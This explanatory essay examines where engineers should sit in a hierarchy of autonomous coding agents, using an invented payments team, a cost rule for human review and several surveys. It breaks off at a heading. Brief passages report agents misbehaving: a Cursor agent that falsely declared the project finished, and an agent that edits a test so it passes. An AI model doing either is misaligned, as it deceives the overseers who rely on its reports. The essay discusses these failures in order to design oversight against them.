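# Where to place the human in a hierarchical system of autonomous coding agents

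## What a hierarchy of coding agents is, and where a person can stand in it

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and changes code, runs commands and works through many steps without a person directing each one. In a hierarchy of coding agents, one agent divides the work among others that write the code, and further agents check the result. By early 2026, such a system could run hundreds of agents on one project for a week. In a human software team, which has a similar structure, the people who plan and check the work are also accountable for it. When agents do the planning and checking too, the people who remain need a new place in the hierarchy. They will have to act before some steps can proceed, but they will only watch others and will never see a great many.

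### One feature request, down the hierarchy and back up

A hypothetical team at a payments company has four engineers, one orchestrator (the agent at the top of the hierarchy), 30 worker agents and two reviewer agents. Customers want to schedule payments for a later date. An engineer writes down the request and specifies that no payment may go out twice and that a customer can cancel until midnight of the day before.

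The orchestrator reads the request and the existing code, then writes a plan that splits the feature into tasks: a new field in the database, a nightly job that sends the payments due that day, a screen for the customer, and tests for all of it. In a larger system, the orchestrator would hand a whole area, such as all the database work, to a planning agent, which would divide it further. The team in this example is small enough for the orchestrator to do all the planning itself.

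Each task goes to a worker agent, which carries out only that task, usually on its own copy of the code. It opens files, runs tests, installs libraries and queries databases. Most of these actions are harmless, but some need permission because they reach beyond the worker's copy or are hard to undo. When the worker finishes, it submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. A reviewer agent reads the pull request and either returns it with objections or passes it. Merging the pull request adds its changes to the code that the whole team shares. Customers notice no change until the release, when the team puts the merged code into use. From then on, a mistake in the nightly job moves real money.

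Workers also send information up the hierarchy. The worker on the nightly job might report that the existing code uses the customer's time zone to determine midnight in one place and the server's in another. The orchestrator can open a new task to fix this or pass the decision to a person, which is called escalation. The team can also add a checkpoint at any stage, where work stops until a person or an automated check lets it continue. Obvious places for one are the plan, the action that needs permission, the pull request and the release.

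### Why the layers arose

A team doesn't have to arrange its agents in layers, and Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, began without them. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a set-up in which agents of equal status coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without holding the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

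Cursor then dropped the locks and let agents read freely, with a write failing if the file had changed in the meantime. That was sturdier, and it exposed a worse problem. The agents made small, safe changes and left the difficult tasks alone, so work churned for long periods and the project did not advance. (The hundreds of agents that made the experiment famous came later, under a hierarchy. Twenty is the only figure Lin gives for agents working as equals.)

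Dividing the agents into roles changed this. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers each took a task and finished it, ignoring the rest. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Fortune (2026) compared the result to a software team. Cursor used this system to try to build a web browser from scratch, and the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

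Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several attempts at dividing the roles. In one early version, the whole cycle waited for the slowest worker. In the next, a single agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed and merged code, and decided when the job was done. It began stopping at random, doing the work itself, and declaring the project finished when it was not. The final design has a root planner that owns the whole request and writes no code, subplanners that each own part of it, and workers that each send back one report, including their doubts and any departures from the task. Cursor removed the judge because it found that agents followed instructions to completion reasonably well without one.

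Cursor also removed an agent it called the integrator, which sat between the workers and the shared code to control quality and resolve conflicts. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it. A person who reviewed every change before it was merged would be in the same position, and would read more slowly than the agent did.

When Cursor required every change to be fully correct, progress stopped over typos, with many agents working on the same small error. To keep the system fast, Cursor accepted a low, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests that such a system needs a separate copy of the code which an agent cleans up before release. Cursor could tolerate the errors because it never intended the browser for outside users. A payments company would have to think harder about which errors it can leave in the shared code, and for how long.

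Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post with the same title as Cursor's, notes that the browser project's automated checks were failing at first and that its code was published without build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, he built the browser and opened Google's home page and his own site. Both were legible and mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus icon floating near the search button. He had expected a result of that quality by 2029.

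But this is one company's account of its own research. Lin reports no trial in which only the structure changed, and he says the wording of the prompts affected the outcome more than either the models or the software around them did. The account is decent evidence that one flat arrangement failed and that a layered one got much further, but weaker evidence about whether other flat arrangements would fail.

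Lin's final system needed no intervention once it had started, but the first browser had an architecture that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin attributes to the original instructions. Agents also used outside libraries for parts they should have written themselves, until the instructions for a later run listed the libraries they must not use. Thousands of agents will carry out a poor instruction as diligently as a good one, so it is worth a person's time to write the few sentences at the top of a hierarchy well.

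A second pressure to add layers comes from the people who use the agents. According to Cognition, which sells a coding agent named Devin, users who run many agents become the bottleneck in managing, planning and reviewing. Some of them have written scripts so that Devins manage other Devins.

### In the loop, on the loop and outside it

*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) provides terms for describing the person's position. Morris, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, separates a "why loop", in which people turn an idea into working software and then revise the idea, from a "how loop", which produces the specifications, code and tests along the way. The how loop contains smaller loops, from a whole feature down to a few lines of code.

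A person outside the loop stays in the why loop, where they set the goal and judge the resulting software, and leaves everything in between to the agents. This is attractive because users care whether the software works, not whether its variable names are clear. Morris replies that agents, too, work faster and go round in circles less often in well-structured code, so the inside of the software still matters to anyone paying for it.

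A person in the loop approves each step, typically by inspecting each piece of code an agent writes. The argument for this is that a developer can sometimes fix in seconds what an agent keeps failing to fix, but agents write code faster than people can inspect it.

Morris prefers people to be on the loop, where they build and maintain what he calls the harness, which consists of the specifications, quality checks and workflow rules that govern the agents. He distinguishes the two positions by what a person does about a bad result. Someone in the loop corrects it or tells the agent to, while someone on the loop changes the harness so that the next result comes out right.

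Other writers use "on the loop" mainly for supervision, where a person watches a running system and can step in. Morris emphasizes design. In practice, a person on the loop does both, because an engineer who never looks at what the agents do has little basis for changing the harness, and the same faults will recur if the harness doesn't change.

The boundaries between these positions are not fixed, either. Morris expects agents to start recommending changes to their own harness, with people approving the recommendations at first and later letting those with certain scores take effect automatically. He concedes that for routine work this may end up much like standing outside the loop.

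Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), cut the ground more finely, by the role a user takes towards an agent:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the doing with the agent, and either can take over from the other.
- A consultant lets the agent lead and supplies knowledge or preferences when it asks.
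- An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step.
- An observer watches, and can stop the agent, but does not otherwise steer it.

They treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability, so a very able agent can still work under an operator. Morris's harness builder does not clearly fit any of the five roles, because they describe how a person interacts with an agent while it works, and the harness builder changes the conditions under which it works.

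Both schemes are easiest to apply to one person and one agent. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) addresses the harder case of many agents. Osmani, a software engineer, starts from a popular ladder by the programmer Steve Yegge, which climbs from using no AI to building one's own orchestrator. He argues that a single rung conflates how far one agent may go before it comes back to a person with how well the person coordinates many agents. He puts these on separate axes, agency and orchestration. For example, an engineer who runs dozens of agents but still tracks task dependencies by hand has a large fleet and very little orchestration, a combination that a single number can't describe.

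Osmani partly departs from his own objection by listing six levels in a single ascending sequence, reasoning that orchestration only enters near the top. But the objection is more convincing than his list, and a hierarchy strengthens it, because the same person can give agents more autonomy at one layer than at another at the same time.

Ordinary use already shows such a split. Osmani relays an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, while Claude did about 80 per cent of the execution. Calling those users "in" or "out" of the loop would miss this division of work.

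### How far one company has gone

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research its agents carry out, using what it calls the R&D Automation Index. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, presents the figures as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude either leads or "collaborates" on more than 90 per cent of the work.

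The words "collaborates" and "leads" come from a scale in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposed catalogue of the tasks that make up AI research, by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". "Leads" therefore overstates the AI's autonomy, since a person still reviews level-4 work and can reject it. No measured area had reached level 5, as Campbell (2026) also reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

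The ratings are Anthropic's own, and Claude helped to make them. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* describes the method: in July 2026 researchers sampled 20 per cent of the work each week, and an agent running on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The results depend heavily on the line between level 3, which holds more than 60 per cent of the work, and level 4. A task's place depends on whether the rater sees "close direction" or "supervision". Epoch AI calls its own way of rating tasks quite subjective. If the rater applied the same standard in both months, such judgements cannot easily explain the jump from under 1 to 26 per cent, but the exact share deserves little weight.

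In November the non-profit evaluator METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This finding is about speed and does not check the index. Outsiders cannot easily check the finding either. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative.

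The numbers from lower in the system are more useful for deciding where to place people. Raj reports that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it ran. A second monitor, which reviews the agents' activity afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those went to people. So by Anthropic's account, people approve the output of the work that Claude leads but see almost none of the individual actions behind it.

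### The invented team's day

The invented payments team is far smaller, but its agents still produce more than its people can review. Each of the four engineers has two hours a day for oversight, or 480 minutes in total. On an ordinary day, the orchestrator writes 6 plans, the workers attempt 1,200 actions that need permission, 60 pull requests arrive, and the team makes 3 releases. On average, each plan leads to 10 pull requests, and each pull request involves 20 permission requests.

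At every one of these layers an engineer could take any of Morris's positions:

| Layer | Items a day | In the loop | On the loop | Outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 6 | An engineer approves each plan before workers start | An engineer writes the rules for planning and looks at how plans turn out | The orchestrator plans from the request alone |
| Actions that need permission | 1,200 | An engineer allows or refuses each one | An engineer sets the rules for an automated approver and watches its log | Workers act without asking anyone |
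| Pull requests | 60 | An engineer reads each one before the merge | An engineer sets the tests and the reviewer agents' instructions, and reads some pull requests | The reviewer agents' verdict settles it |
| Releases | 3 | An engineer starts each release | An engineer sets the conditions for automatic release and watches for errors | Merged code goes straight to customers |

An automated approver is a model or rule that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a person. Without one, a team with engineers in the loop at every layer would face 1,269 decisions a day, at about 23 seconds each. These figures don't measure how well a person decides at that pace.

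Suppose instead that one engineer oversees the scheduled-payments feature from plan to release. She approves the plan in the morning and starts the release herself. In between, an automated approver applies rules she wrote last month, and she reads only the pull requests that touch the nightly job. She also answers the orchestrator when it asks which midnight counts. In Morris's terms, she is in the loop for the plan, the release and a few pull requests, and on the loop for the rest. In the terms of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, she is an approver at the release, a consultant on the midnight question and an observer of nearly everything the workers do.

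Whether this invented team keeps "a human in the loop" therefore depends on the layer. Four engineers can easily be in the loop for the nine plans and releases each day, but keeping them in the loop for the other 1,260 items is harder.

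## Deciding which decisions a person must make

The invented payments team can't have an engineer make all 1,269 of its daily decisions, so it has to choose which ones need a person. Choosing by layer alone works badly because one layer can hold very different decisions. Among the 1,200 actions that need permission, one worker may want to delete rows from a test database while another wants to change the structure of the live database. The team has to sort decisions by kind, and it can do most of this before the agents start work.

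### Five questions to ask of each decision

The engineers begin by listing the decisions that come up at each layer, from the goals of the product down to edits in a single file. The list should include choices that people rarely think of as decisions, such as which library a worker installs or how it stores a date. The engineers then ask five questions about each entry:

- Can the team undo it? Engineers can reverse a merge in minutes. They can reverse the code that sent a payment twice just as quickly, but the money stays gone.
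- How large is its blast radius, meaning how many systems, people or data can it harm if it is wrong? A mistake in a worker's own copy of the code harms nobody, while one in the live database can reach every customer.
- Can a test check it? An automated test can confirm that a cancelled payment never goes out, but not that customers will understand the cancellation screen.
- Is the goal clear? The request lets customers cancel until midnight and leaves open whose midnight counts.
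- Must a person answer for it by law or contract?

If a law or contract requires a person to make a decision, the team doesn't need to consider anything else. A person also needs to settle any unclear goal, but agents can do the work after that. For example, once an engineer has chosen a time zone, a worker agent can write the code. Agents can make the remaining decisions that are easy to undo and test and would affect little if wrong.

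A decision should count as testable only if the worker cannot edit the test that checks it. Osmani (2026) warns in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* that an agent asked to make a test pass may change the test instead of fixing the code. Irreversible decisions are probably a small part of the list, since irreversible actions made up 0.8 per cent of those on Anthropic's public API, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

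### Hard to check, costly to undo

A shorter version of the procedure comes from PostHog's *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a newsletter by a company that sells tools to software developers. PostHog keeps only two of the questions, whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is cheap to undo, and combines them into four levels of autonomy:

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
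| Easy to check | The agent works alone, for example on routine library updates | The agent does the work, and a safety check stands before the merge |
| Hard to check | The agent drafts, and a person reviews and merges | A person does the work, with the agent as an assistant |

A PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite the program that interprets every database query at the company. He barely read the new code, because an automated check could verify its results. But a fault would have affected every query, so the new version first ran in the background on live traffic and then took over in stages.

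Another engineer had to change an assumption that indirectly affected every feature flag (a switch that turns part of a product on or off for particular users). He couldn't find all the code that relied on it with a text search, and the change involved customers' live settings. He made the core change by hand, then gave agents the safer job of copying the new logic into PostHog's libraries for four programming languages, which was most of the typing.

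In the box for work that is hard to check and easy to undo, PostHog treats mistakes as easy to undo because the code remains a draft until a person has verified it. A team that drops this review because mistakes are easy to undo would therefore make them harder to undo. It is safer to ask how hard a mistake would be to undo after the merge.

A model that makes half as many mistakes needs less checking, other things being equal, so PostHog goes too far when it also claims that the right level doesn't depend on how good the model is. But a better model does not make a deleted database easier to recover. The effects of error rate and recoverability are easier to separate with numbers.

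### What a look is worth

Let p be the chance that an action contains a fault, L the loss if the fault goes through, d the chance that a person who looks will catch it, and c the cost of looking. If nobody looks, the team can expect to lose p × L. If an engineer looks, the team pays c and still loses p × L × (1 − d) to the faults she misses. Looking is the cheaper choice when

p × L × d > c

Suppose a worker on the invented team wants to delete some test data. There is a 2 per cent chance that it has picked the wrong data, which would take $50 of work to restore. An engineer who checked the deletion first would catch the mistake four times in five, so her check would save 0.02 × $50 × 0.8 = $0.80 on average. The check would take her three minutes, which costs $5 at $100 an hour, so she should not do it.

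Now suppose a worker is about to run a migration that changes the structure of the production database, which holds customers' live records. The chance of a fault is only 1 per cent and the engineer would catch just half of the faults, but a bad migration would cost $200,000. Her review would save an average of 0.01 × $200,000 × 0.5 = $1,000 and cost $50 for half an hour of her time. She should review it, even though the migration is less likely to be faulty than the deletion and she is worse at spotting the fault.

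The probability p should be the chance of a fault that the automated checks have missed. If a rehearsal on a copy of the database catches nine faults in ten, p falls to 0.1 per cent and a human review of the migration saves $100, which still exceeds its $50 cost but by a much smaller margin. The cost c should include the time that agents spend waiting, and it rises when the engineers are busy. Once their 480 minutes are full, a new review must be worth more than whatever it displaces. Reviewing the migration saves about $33 per minute of attention, while reviewing the deletion saves about 27 cents.

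Turan (2026), an independent researcher, builds a similar trade-off into a test of an automated approver in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The penalty for allowing a forbidden action is 50 times the penalty for interrupting a person. If every action were either harmless or forbidden, the approver should call a person whenever the chance of a forbidden action exceeded 2 per cent. On Turan's test set, which consists largely of hard cases, sending almost every action to a person gave the lowest penalty. Turan concedes that the ratio was a choice and that a less extreme one would change the result.

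### Where the arithmetic fails

Teams seldom know p, because a new model or a new kind of task has no record on their code. But they can calculate the value of p above which a human review is worthwhile. That value is 0.05 per cent (one fault in 2,000) for the migration and 12.5 per cent (one in eight) for the deletion. An engineer who doesn't know whether migrations fail once in 50 times or once in 500 can still be sure that they deserve a review.

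The method is less useful when the break-even point falls within the range of plausible values. Suppose that a bad library would cost the invented team $2,000, that having an engineer check a new library costs $10, and that the engineer catches half of the bad ones. Checking is worth the money if more than 1 per cent of new libraries are bad, but nobody on the team knows the actual percentage. The sensible course is to check every new library for a few weeks and count the bad ones.

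Faults can also share a cause. Thirty workers who follow the same mistaken plan will all make the same mistake, so a team that estimates each worker's chance of error separately will underestimate the damage. This is a reason for a person to review plans. On the invented team, one faulty plan affects ten pull requests and 200 permission requests.

A second difficulty is that some losses have no sensible upper limit. If an agent leaks every customer's bank details, the company may not survive, and the rule's result depends on a guess at L. Under the rule, an engineer will review the action, but review is too weak a protection when the engineer misses half of the faults. It is better to make the loss impossible or to cap it. The team can deny workers access to live customer data. It can also stop the nightly payment job after a fixed sum until an engineer confirms the rest, which makes it possible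 to put a number on L.

Teams are most likely to miss failures that come from small choices adding up to an architecture. One worker stores a payment date in the customer's time zone and another uses the server's. Either choice would cost perhaps $20 to change that day, so the rule doesn't require a person to review it. Two months later, 200 pull requests depend on both, and changing either takes weeks. The rule misses this because it estimates the cost of changing each choice as if nothing would be built on it.

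There is some evidence of this drift in practice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of the developers surveyed had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Osmani describes merging an agent's feature after its tests passed. When he returned a few days later to adjust it, he could not explain how it worked and had to go through it step by step before he could direct the agent.

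An engineer has to fix this by making the underlying choice once, as an architectural decision that binds every worker, because care over individual changes cannot fix it. Someone also has to read the accumulated code now and then to see the combined effect of the small choices.

### Where developers want agents to stop

The five questions and the cost rule are reasoning about where a person should decide, and working developers might put the stops elsewhere. Wu and colleagues surveyed people who already use coding agents about where they would put them. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and those that failed attention checks.

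Of these developers, 65 per cent wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, which fits the questions about undoing and blast radius. Fifty-seven per cent wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, which fits the question about goals.

The developers also reported why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Fifty-four per cent stepped in because the agent's approach was wrong or overcomplicated, 51 per cent because it changed more than they had requested, and only 34 per cent because of a risky or destructive command.

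People tended to want stops where they had seen agents go wrong. Among those who had stepped in over excessive time or spending, 63 per cent wanted a check-in when an agent used more than expected, compared with 20 per cent of the others. This is reasonable, but a team that places stops by experience alone will have none for kinds of disaster it hasn't yet had.

The sample is not representative, since all respondents were current users of agents and nearly two thirds lived in the United States. They also reported their habits from memory. Wu and colleagues asked about preferences and did not measure whether a stop at any of these points prevents harm.

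For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe in their own words where they did and did not want AI in their work. The researchers then placed 1,535 answers about particular tasks on a five-step scale of autonomy. In 74 per cent of these answers, developers would let AI do no more than produce work that took effect only after they approved it. Developers granted AI less autonomy in design and planning than in writing code, because they saw mistakes there as consequential and hard to reverse. They granted it more in testing and in scanning for security problems.

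Some of the reasons developers gave had nothing to do with risk. The more they identified with a task and enjoyed it, the less autonomy they would give an AI, and one kept programming because they liked the challenge. Enjoyment is a good reason to write some code by hand, but the team should list those tasks separately from the decisions that are dangerous to delegate. When an engineer insists on keeping a decision, the team should find out whether the reason is risk or personal preference.

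### Judging whether the work is good enough

Quality is the hardest item on the list to sort because there is often no test for it. Developers seem to divide it into two jobs, finding problems and deciding whether the work is good enough. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each of 19 kinds of work. For reviewing a change to find gaps and risks, 36 per cent chose mainly or only the human, 36 per cent mainly or only the agent, and the rest an equal share. For the final judgment that a change is ready to ship, 86 per cent chose the human. Most also kept for themselves the decisions about what a task must achieve (83 per cent) and what counts as evidence that it works (73 per cent), while 78 per cent gave mechanical clean-up to the agent. The respondents were mostly German and came from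 the researchers' networks and LinkedIn, so the exact shares matter less than the gap between the two jobs.

An experiment on AI research suggests that the developers are right to separate the two. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and could start further agents. Each agent had to produce a paper in six days, with $3,000 for use of the model and a separate allowance for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

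The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly motivated experiments, impenetrable writing and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. One agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

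The two authoring agents could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the authoring agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have changed the research design. When one of the outside tools was more lenient than the rest, both authoring agents gave its approval too much weight. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

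So the agents could find faults, but they could not tell which ones were serious enough to invalidate the work, or when to abandon an approach and start again. A software team might have the same problem with its reviewer agents. They can raise useful objections to a plan, but an engineer should decide whether the plan is still worth pursuing.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They also point out that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer recognizes quality or simply rejects everything. Research is also an unfavourable case for agents, because no test exists for a good idea. The result therefore applies more to judgments, such as whether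 an orchestrator's design is sound, than to things that can be tested, such as whether the nightly job pays each customer once.

### Why two people will sort the same list differently

Careful people will disagree about the answers to these questions. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 agent actions as safe, needing approval, or forbidden. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52.

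Fleiss' kappa measures how far several reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. If P is the share of pairs of labels that match, averaged over all the items, and Pe is the share that would match if the reviewers assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions, then

kappa = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if 40 per cent of pairs would match by chance, reviewers who matched on 71 per cent would have a kappa of (0.71 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.52. That is roughly half of the distance from chance to full agreement, a level Turan calls moderate.

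Most of the disagreement came from the pragmatic reviewer, who labelled 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious reviewer labelled 45 safe. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well. The reviewers disagreed about actions such as installing a package or putting code on a staging server, where engineers try it before release. Reviewers can fully understand such an action and still differ on how much risk is acceptable.

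Turan's figure doesn't show how often human engineers would disagree over an ordinary day's actions, because Turan chose roles that were bound to disagree and weighted the set towards hard cases. But surveys of real developers also suggest that individuals differ considerably. When Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy people gave agents across 11 activities, differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation and differences between activities for only 2.1 per cent, with most of the remainder unexplained. In the Microsoft study by Choudhuri and colleagues, the type of task had a clearer effect, but the statistical model still explained far more of the variation once it allowed for differences between individuals.

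If each engineer on the invented team sets permissions alone, the safeguards around a migration will depend on who is supervising it. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions together. To do this, each engineer can answer the five questions separately before the team compares lists. Someone can check any disputed facts, such as whether a backup exists. If the engineers disagree about how much risk to accept, the team has to pick a rule, and relaxing the stricter one later is easier than tightening the looser one after an accident.

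### The invented team's list

The table below shows one reasonable outcome for the invented team. It applies only if no law or contract requires a person to make any of the decisions listed, since such a requirement would settle that row.

Changes to the agents' own permissions have their own row because they alter who makes the decisions in the other rows. An engineer can reverse the setting in seconds, but she can't reverse what agents did while it was in force. If a worker gains the right to run migrations without asking, the team loses a human review worth $1,000 at every migration from then on. Agents may propose changes to their permissions, but the team should make it technically impossible for them to apply those changes. In a survey by Ververs and colleagues, 69 per cent of agent users likewise assigned the design of safety boundaries and working environments mainly or entirely to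 the human.

| Decision | Can the team undo it? | What can it harm? | Can a test check it? | Is the goal clear? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product goals | Slowly, once customers rely on them | Every customer | No | Only after people set it | The engineers |
| Architecture and shared conventions | At great cost, once other code depends on them | All later code | Partly | Often not | An engineer, from options the orchestrator proposes |
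| What counts as proof that a feature works | Yes, but not faults already released | Every change that relies on the proof | No | Only after people set it | An engineer; agents may draft the tests |
| Changes to the agents' own permissions | The setting, but not its effects | Everything the new permission reaches | Partly | Usually | An engineer, always |
| Plan for a feature | Cheaply, before work starts | About 10 pull requests | Partly | Depends on the request | An engineer approves |
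| Release | The code, but not payments already sent | Customers and their money | Partly | Yes | An engineer starts it |
| Production database migration | Often not | Every customer's records | Partly, on a copy | Yes | An engineer approves each one |
| Pull request that touches payments | Yes, until release | Customers' money, after release | Mostly | Usually | An engineer, after the reviewer agents |
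| Other pull requests | Yes | Usually one feature | Mostly | Usually | Tests and reviewer agents |
| Installing a library | Yes, unless it has already run harmful code | The worker's copy, then the product | Partly | Yes | Automated approver for listed libraries, an engineer for new ones |
| Deleting test data | Yes, with some work | The test database | Yes | Yes | Automated approver |
| File edits in a worker's own copy | Yes | That copy | Yes | Yes | The worker agent |

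## Naming the person who answers for the result

In several rows of the invented team's list, an agent or an automated approver makes the decision. Suppose one of those decisions is wrong and a customer's rent goes out twice. She will want an explanation and her money back, and an agent has no money to repay her. So the team also has to decide who answers for each result.

### Doing, deciding and answering

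When a programmer wrote a nightly payment job by hand, the same person did the work, decided that it was good enough to release, and answered for it if it failed. Few teams had reason to distinguish these responsibilities. In a hierarchy of agents, worker agents write the code, agents and people share the decision to release it, and people still answer for the result.

Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, similarly distinguishes the "verdict", the decision to ship, block or redirect a piece of work, from "answerability", being able to explain that decision when asked. He wants people to hold both, because agents can choose, merge and escalate within a policy but cannot bear the consequences. This argument supports human answerability better than it supports human verdicts. Somebody has to bear the consequences, but a reviewer agent may judge a small change to the cancellation screen perfectly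 well even though it doesn't bear them.

Answering for a result means explaining it, accepting a penalty if the work was careless, and compensating for any harm. An agent can do part of the explaining, although its account may not match what produced its behaviour. It can't be penalised or compensate a customer, because it has no salary or licence to lose and owns nothing. A team can withdraw an agent's permissions or switch to another model, and often should, but this is a repair made at the company's expense, not a penalty for the agent.

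The law could try to change this. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed it. The idea has a precedent, since companies are legal persons too, but a company has its own assets and directors who can lose their positions. An agent's assets would have to come from whoever deployed it, so the deployer would still end up paying.

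Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* compares the engineer to a manager, who is in charge of a department without reviewing everything its staff do. The comparison reasonably suggests that a person can answer for work she hasn't read. It is weaker in one respect, because a manager's staff also answer for their own work, and people who could lose their jobs over a bad release have a reason to speak up before it. The agents below an engineer don't have that reason. They will report doubts if their instructions require it, as Cursor's workers did, so the team has to include that requirement.

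### What an owner needs

A named owner is the identified person who answers for a result, with the authority to refuse or stop it. Writing a name in a document does not make someone an owner in this sense. She needs four things:

- **Authority to refuse.** She can block a release without asking her manager, and nobody holds the delay against her. If she has refused nothing for months, either the work is excellent or she doesn't really have this authority. The team can check by asking when a refusal last held.
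- **Information to judge by.** She can see the plan, the test results, the reviewer agents' objections and any departure from the task. She should not assume that directing the agents has taught her the code. Osmani cites a randomized trial by Anthropic in which engineers who wrote code with AI scored 50 per cent on a comprehension quiz, against 67 per cent for those who worked without it.
- **Time to use it.** The hours have to be in her schedule, and other work must not push them out.
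- **A known scope.** She knows which code and which actions are hers before anything breaks. If two engineers asked separately who owns the nightly job give different names, it has no owner.

Osmani suggests that each codebase could have an "accountability contract", which records the checks and evidence behind a change and who was accountable for accepting it. Before code reaches users, he wants someone to explain why it should exist, why it is safe enough, and what they will do when it is wrong. The last question is probably the quickest test of ownership, because an engineer who doesn't know how to halt a nightly job can't usefully own it.

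### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what happens when a person has the responsibility without these conditions. The term comes from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the controls absorbs the blame when a system they could barely control fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

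One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system told a valve to close, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the designers had given them an indicator that did not measure whether the valve was closed. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation normally handled.

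Suppose the invented payments company responds to a double payment by requiring one engineer to approve all 60 pull requests a day and answer for any fault in them. If she spends all of her two hours of oversight on this, she has two minutes for each pull request. She will see the changed lines but seldom the plan behind them, and much of the code will be unfamiliar. She is allowed to refuse any pull request, but refusing ten holds up ten tasks and perhaps a release, and she will have to justify that to colleagues who are waiting.

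If one pull request in 50 contains a serious fault and she catches a quarter of the faults at this speed, the 60 pull requests a day contain 1.2 faults on average, and 0.9 of them get past her. Over 20 working days, she approves 18 faults on the record. The company will always know whom to blame, but it will learn much less about what it could fix, which is the plans and reviewer instructions that let the faults through.

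People may well read more carefully when their name is on the result, and a customer who complains gets a reply from someone identifiable. But even a careful reviewer can't do twenty minutes of checking in two. Thoughtworks expects a person who insists on checking every change either to slow the agents down or to approve code she doesn't understand.

The rule would be reasonable if the engineer could refuse to take on more pull requests than she can read. The rest would wait or go to another owner. Her time would then limit the number of approvals, and if the queue grew, the company would have to decide whether to hire, slow down or accept less checking. That decision belongs to the company's managers, who would otherwise leave it to her without saying so.

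### Four ways to choose the owner

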